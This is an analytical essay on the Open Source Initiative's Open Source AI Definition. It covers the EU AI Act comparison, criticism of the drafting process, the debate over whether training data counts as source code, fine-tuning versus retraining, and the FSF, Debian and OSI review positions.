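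Open-source providers must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence does not count as open source if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it restricts companies above a certain number of users, as Llama's does. The provider also cannot charge for the model.

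| | AI Act waiver | OSAID |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Required | Required |
| Training code | Not required | Required |
| Training data | Public summary | Enough detail to build an equivalent system |
| Charging for copies | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Very large models | Excluded if they pose systemic risk | Included |

An open-weights model under Apache 2.0 can therefore benefit from the waiver without meeting the OSAID. A participant in the forum discussion of draft 0.0.9 complained that OSI's data clause mirrored the language of the Act. Both ask for "sufficiently detailed" information, but the Act's summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, and it doesn't have to enable anyone to build a model.

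Some forum members feared that a weak definition would open a loophole in the Act. This seems unlikely, because the Act has its own test and requires less training material than the OSAID does. OSI's definition could still affect how officials interpret "open source", so OSI has a reason to make the definition clear.

### Complaints about the process

The choice of systems annoyed people from the start. Llama 2 and BLOOM both had restrictive licences, and forum members asked why OSI was studying them when Mistral had released models under Apache 2.0. OSI replied that licences were irrelevant at that stage, because the groups only had to identify the components people needed. It doubted that studying more systems would change the results and said it had a schedule to keep.

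Meta's role caused more suspicion. Two of the eight members of the Llama 2 group worked for the company, and Sam found that one of them had always voted against requiring data. OSI had deliberately included model creators or advisers in each group for their technical knowledge. Three of the six listed members of the Pythia group came from EleutherAI, and most of that group wanted to require training data for the freedom to study.

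The −1 votes are also poor evidence of a plan by Meta. By Sam's count, the member Stefano Zacchiroli cast the most. He is a computer scientist who wanted OSI to require training data, and he was surprised to learn what effect his votes had. Meta's spokesperson told heise online (*AI definition*) that the company disagreed with the finished definition.

Sam makes the broader accusation that OSI had settled the data question in advance and that the process reflected the interests of sponsors such as Google and Cisco. He cites the first town hall in January 2024, where someone asked whether a detailed description of the data might be sufficient. But asking that question doesn't prove that anyone had decided the answer. The board's demand for existing examples is better evidence that a full-data rule never had much chance, with no need to assume a hidden motive.

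Critics also objected to settling a technical question by vote. OSI replied in the *We heard you* thread that the process "was not supposed to be democratic" and aimed to include a wide range of interests. It agreed that the votes showed no consensus and said they had only supplied a working hypothesis. Yet its FAQ presents the working groups' preference for code over data as support for the final rule. Zacchiroli's position seems fairer. He thought OSI was entitled to make a political decision about training data, but asked it not to claim that the groups had agreed.

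Bradley Kuhn, a longtime free-software advocate, argues in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”* (2024) that OSI acted too quickly. He says it had only a tiny sample of generative AI systems to learn from at the time, and that fitting the definition to an existing system was bound to legitimise the first developers' habits. OSI replies that waiting would have let companies define the term through their marketing. That explains why it wanted to publish something quickly, but a provisional definition could have served the same purpose.

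OSI accepted some of this criticism in its final report. It acknowledged that the pace had sometimes hindered consensus, that people had mistaken the vote for a democratic decision, and that some companies had lacked time to agree on an official position. For future work it recommended a clear plan from the start and a longer timetable with pauses for reflection. It also said its AI committee would suggest revisions to the definition every quarter.

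## Can people study and modify an AI system without its training data?

OSI and its critics agree that anyone with a model's parameters can fine-tune it without seeing the original training data, but that nobody can remove a document from that data and repeat the training unless they have the rest. They disagree about whether fine-tuning is enough to count as freedom to modify, and about how much people can learn about a model from a description of its data.

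### Is training data source code?

Some critics compare training to compilation, with the data as the source code and the parameters as the binary. On this view, a developer who withholds the data has released only the binary. Luca Antiga, chief technology officer of Lightning AI, makes a version of this argument in BigDATAwire's *OSI Open AI Definition Stops Short of Requiring Open Data* (2024). If the data is even a significant part of the source, Antiga says, the result is "an open source AI whose source is not open".

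The Open Source Initiative (OSI) rejects the comparison in its FAQ, arguing that a model acquires abilities nobody programmed and that practitioners do not necessarily use the training data when they change a trained model. OSI's *Takeaways from the “Defining Open AI” community workshop* (2023) reports that the presenter started from this second point, assuming that the original dataset was not the preferred form for modification, and then asked about 40 participants how much of it people would need. Some AI developers said they could manage without it if they had a precise enough description. Others added that people can fine-tune a model, unlike a binary.

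A contributor to the OSI forum thread *Training data access* goes further, saying that a model is not analogous to a binary because its calculations are exactly defined whether or not anyone knows the training data. But a binary isn't source code, even though its instructions are exactly defined too.

The argument about fine-tuning is stronger, because fine-tuning is a normal way to change a model, even for the company that trained it, while patching a binary is slow and awkward. This makes the parameters one preferred form for modification, but there could be others, since the form someone prefers depends on the change they want to make. A commenter on the Open Source Initiative's *A Journey toward defining Open Source AI* points out that practitioners also select, filter and de-duplicate data before they "compile" it into a model.

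OSI's FAQ is not consistent about this, since it also counts all legally shareable data as part of the preferred form.

### Using and sharing a model

Running a model requires its parameters and inference code, and sharing it requires permission to copy them. The training data adds little to either freedom, which is consistent with the working groups' votes.

Antiga worries about legal risk. He thinks businesses will hesitate to use a model if they can't see what went into it, because they won't have the assurance they get from software under Apache 2.0. Publishing the data would let a company's lawyers look for problems, but it wouldn't make the training lawful or stop a copyright holder from suing. Antiga expects the industry to add its own conditions on data to OSI's definition.

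### What fine-tuning can and cannot change

Unlike fine-tuning, retraining starts again from random values, so it requires a whole dataset and far more computing power.

| Change | Fine-tuning | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Add a task, a language or a writing style | Usually enough | Rarely worth the cost |
| Stop the model refusing certain requests | Usually enough | Unnecessary |
| Correct a wrong answer | Often works, but related errors may remain | Works if someone can find and fix the cause in the data |
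| Remove the influence of a source | May suppress it without erasing it | Works if the trainer has the rest of the data |
| Replace the architecture | Mostly impractical | Necessary |

Suppose a publisher retracts 200 fraudulent medical articles that a developer used to train a model. Each article slightly changed many parameters that other documents also shaped, so no particular group of parameters holds the articles. Someone without the training data could fine-tune the model to give better answers about the drugs those articles covered, but it might still repeat the false findings when a user words a question differently. The developer can delete the articles from the training data and retrain the model.

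In *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study, O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering text about biological threats out of the data. They then tried to teach the models the missing material, using up to 300 million tokens of it. The filtered models resisted this far better than models whose safeguards had been added after training, and the filtering did no visible harm to unrelated abilities. Filtering did not stop a model from using dangerous information in the prompt. The study is good evidence that changing the training data can achieve things that fine-tuning can't. However, the researchers built new models from a corpus they had, so it doesn't show that people always need the original data to modify an existing model.

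OSI accepts that people may want to retrain, and its FAQ suggests that they could drop the nonpublic data and train a new system on the rest. This works when the nonpublic data is what they want to remove. If they only want to remove something else, such as the retracted articles, they have to find a substitute for the nonpublic data. The removal and the substitution will then both affect the new model, and it will be hard to tell which caused a particular change.

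Most people could not afford to retrain a large model even with all its data, which weakens the critics' case a little. But universities, companies and governments could, and software freedom has never depended on every user being a programmer. In explaining the preferred form, OSI says that everyone should have "the same rights and ability to fork as the original developers". Forking a system means developing a separate version of it. If a developer withholds some data, outsiders can still modify the system in many useful ways, but they do not have the same ability as the developer.

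### What people can learn from the data

Researchers can study a model quite thoroughly without its training data. They can test it for bias, measure which internal values change with different inputs, and alter those values to see how the output changes. With the data, they can also investigate where a behaviour came from.

OLMoTrace, which Jiacheng Liu and colleagues at Ai2 released in 2025, searches the trillions of tokens of text used to train an Olmo model for long word-for-word matches with the model's answer. Within seconds, it shows the user the documents that contain the longer and more distinctive matches. In the researchers' examples, the tool found matches for factual claims, a step in a mathematical calculation and a phrase in a creative story. The researchers caution that a match does not prove that the document caused the answer. Even so, a user can check whether a false claim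 was in the training text, which a summary of the dataset could not reveal.

Stella Biderman and colleagues tested cause and effect more directly in an experiment with Pythia, reported in 2023. They went back to checkpoints from late in training and repeated the last part with masculine pronouns in the data replaced by feminine ones. The resulting models showed less gender stereotyping on the researchers' tests. Because the rest of the data and its order stayed the same, the researchers could attribute the difference to the pronouns. Someone with substitute data could run a similar experiment on a new model but could not learn as much about Pythia itself. The experiment also relied on checkpoints, which the OSAID does not require, so releasing the data alone would not have been enough.

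The Open Source Initiative says developers may need to check someone else's model for issues such as bias, copyright problems and data poisoning (planting harmful examples in the training data) before they build on it. A good description of that data would help them check for bias, for instance by showing that a medical dataset contains few women. It would be much less useful for detecting poisoning, because the original developer may not know about the planted examples.

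### A test for modifying, applied to studying

The FAQ acknowledges that training data is important for studying modern machine-learning systems. But the definition says that exercising the freedoms, including the freedom to study, requires access only to the preferred form for modifying the system. This works for software because programmers study and edit the same source code. In AI, someone might need the parameters to modify a model and the dataset to study it.

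Even if OSI is right that practitioners can modify models without the training data, it doesn't follow that they can study them without it. The commenter on *A Journey toward defining Open Source AI* concluded that if data is essential for studying the system, the definition must require it. OSI can reply that data information makes some study possible, and that the freedom to study has never guaranteed an answer to every question. That reply is reasonable for patient records, but less convincing for data that the developer could legally publish, whose release the FAQ requires but version 1.0 does not.

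The clause on data information doesn't ensure that people can study a system, because two "substantially equivalent" systems could perform equally well even if one had learned a false claim from a document that the other never saw. OSI could separately require developers to release whatever people need to study the system, except data that the developers cannot share.

### Should the public be able to reproduce the system?

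Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports free-software projects, objects that the definition does not let the public reproduce the scientific process of building a model. In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”*, he calls openly available, freely licensed training data the "ideal and preferred form for modification", but says he is unsure whether anything less is unacceptable. He expects answering that question to take at least a decade. He wanted OSI to publish its text as "current recommendations" and to consult the novelists, musicians and other artists whose work developers use for training.

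OSI replies that its software definition also enables reproducibility without requiring it. This is true, but the comparison is limited. Anyone with a program's complete source code can normally build a working copy, even if it is not identical bit for bit. Someone with only a description of some of the training data has to collect different data and hope for a similar result.

Hatta (2026) goes further than Kuhn, arguing in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* that users should be able to rebuild a model exactly, because otherwise they cannot verify that the published parameters came from the stated data and code. Releasing the dataset would not guarantee this, since the result also depends on random numbers, software versions and hardware. Exact reproduction is possible in some cases, and Hatta cites work by Chen and colleagues that achieved it for seven deep-learning models. But it would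 be an extremely demanding condition for calling a large model open source, and it would exclude models whose data is entirely public.

### Must the data itself be free?

In their 2025 slides, *Free Software Foundation's criteria for free machine learning applications*, Kooyman and Siewicz say that training data should be free and that users should be able to retrain a system from scratch as well as continue its existing training. PulseAugur's *Free Software Foundation defines criteria for freedom in machine learning* reports that the foundation's working group has finished and that a formal definition is being drafted. The definition will require that the software, training data and related scripts respect the four freedoms and that users can redistribute the parameters.

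The foundation accepts that a developer may have valid moral reasons to withhold medical data, according to a statement quoted in the OSI forum thread *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*. It would still call the application nonfree, but using it could be "ethically excusable". A reply from OSI's side in the thread calls this very similar to OSI's position and notes that both organisations deny that training data is source code in the usual sense.

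OSI and the foundation agree on that, and both recognise good reasons for withholding data. Their dispute is about labels, and they would give the same hospital model different ones. The foundation's approach lets people defend a useful system without pretending that its users have every freedom. OSI's approach is more useful to a hospital that wants to release everything it legally can and get some credit for it.

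Debian considered a similar rule in April 2025. Mo Zhou, a Debian developer, proposed that a model released without its original training data or program should not be considered to comply with the project's free software guidelines. Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) lists eight supporters. The proposal would have kept such models out of "main", the part of the archive that forms the official system, but it left open whether Debian could distribute them in its "non-free" section. An appendix published by Debian notes that some of these models might satisfy the OSAID.

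One participant in the Debian debate reported that several people active in machine learning considered the weights the preferred form for modification. Stoutner (2025), in *Re*, a message to the mailing list, replied that training data is one of the preferred forms, and was happy for models without it to go into Debian's non-free section. Zhou withdrew the proposal before a vote, accepting that the project needed more time to discuss it, so the withdrawal is weak evidence of how Debian's developers would have voted.

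### Does AI need its own definition?

Bruce Perens and Amanda Brock think OSI should have kept to the original Open Source Definition. Both told FOSS Force about a year after the launch that they had not changed their minds.

Perens, who drafted that definition's forerunner, says the definition is easy to apply to AI. He worries that if a model retains its conversations, its users become contributors, and many would not want their conversations made public. This is more of a problem for a rule that requires all the data than for the OSAID, which lets developers describe private records instead of releasing them. Many chatbots also store memories separately from the model's parameters, so a developer could release the model without the memories.

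Perens also points out that the OSAID has not stopped openwashing, the practice of calling something open source when it is not. He says that most AI vendors have not accepted OSI's authority and that Meta is the most glaring example. OSI admits that many people still use "open source AI" to mean open weights. It cannot forbid this because, as Kuhn notes, it has no trademark on "open source". The definition gives journalists and officials a standard for checking companies' claims, but there is little sign that it has changed how the largest companies advertise.

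Brock, the chief executive of OpenUK and a former OSI board member, would define openness separately for software, data, models and weights because each raises different legal questions. An "Open Model Definition" could fill the gap between software and data. Separate labels would tell people exactly what they were getting, but they would also let a company advertise an open model while withholding the code and data behind it. OSI's rule for individual elements is meant to prevent this.

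Brock blames the OSAID for encouraging others to write their own definitions, citing a report sponsored by Meta. That may be partly right, but companies were already applying the term "open source" too loosely before OSI began drafting the OSAID.

### Too strict, or not a matter for one threshold

Other critics think OSI asks for too much. Jordan Maris of OSI acknowledged this complaint in a talk covered by the Joomla Community Magazine, noting that no major commercial AI release met the criteria. A looser definition would admit more models, but mostly by dropping the requirements for training code and data information, and the term "open weights" already covers models released without them.

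A graded scale of openness would avoid some of the argument. The Model Openness Framework has three classes, and Hatta notes that the highest requires the raw training datasets as well as checkpoints and logs. With such a scale, developers who publish their data can get credit for it without everyone else's model being labelled closed. The scale is compatible with OSI's threshold, because a system could pass the OSAID and also have a class that researchers could use to check whether the data is available.

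Mozilla supported the OSAID as a compromise. Mozilla strategist Ayah Bdeir conceded that the definition's position on data "may not be a perfect place to be", but feared that a gold standard no developer met could backfire. The Common Pile has since weakened that argument for language models, but not for medical models.

EleutherAI, which publishes large datasets of its own, has also worked with the Open Source Initiative (OSI). It took part in an October 2024 workshop on open data, according to OSI's *Open Data and Open Source AI*. This suggests it saw value in the project, but taking part doesn't mean it endorsed the data rule.

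### The repeal campaign and OSI's review

Three days after the launch, Kuhn promised to stand for OSI's board solely to repeal the definition and reissue it as recommendations. He predicted that repeal would become harder once organisations relied on version 1.0, and warned that, under OSI's rules, the board could reject the election results. In 2025 he ran alongside Richard Fontana, a lawyer with similar aims. OSI left both out of the count because they had not signed the required board agreement, so the result doesn't show how many voters wanted repeal.

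OSI chose to review the definition instead. Its plans for 2025 included a working group to record major issues, a look at AI beyond language models and a call for public comments. All Things Open's *12 Months After OSAID v.1* (2025) advertised a session on recommendations to the board for an updated version.

The first Open Source AI Salon followed in Raleigh on 21 October 2026, with another scheduled for Barcelona six days later. The Open Source Initiative describes the salons as small discussions of the definition's effects and future, with people from universities, industry, government and civil society. They follow the Chatham House Rule, so participants may repeat what they hear but not who said it. In its *Open Source AI Salon* invitation for Raleigh, the Open Source Initiative also asked guests not to share the registration link. This privacy may help people speak frankly, but outsiders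 will find it hard to see who influenced the result, as they did after the 2023 workshops.

The review has not yet produced a new version, and OSAID 1.0 remains in force. The website menu on the Open Source Initiative's *ATO 2026* (2026), published on 1 December, still lists OSAID 1.0.
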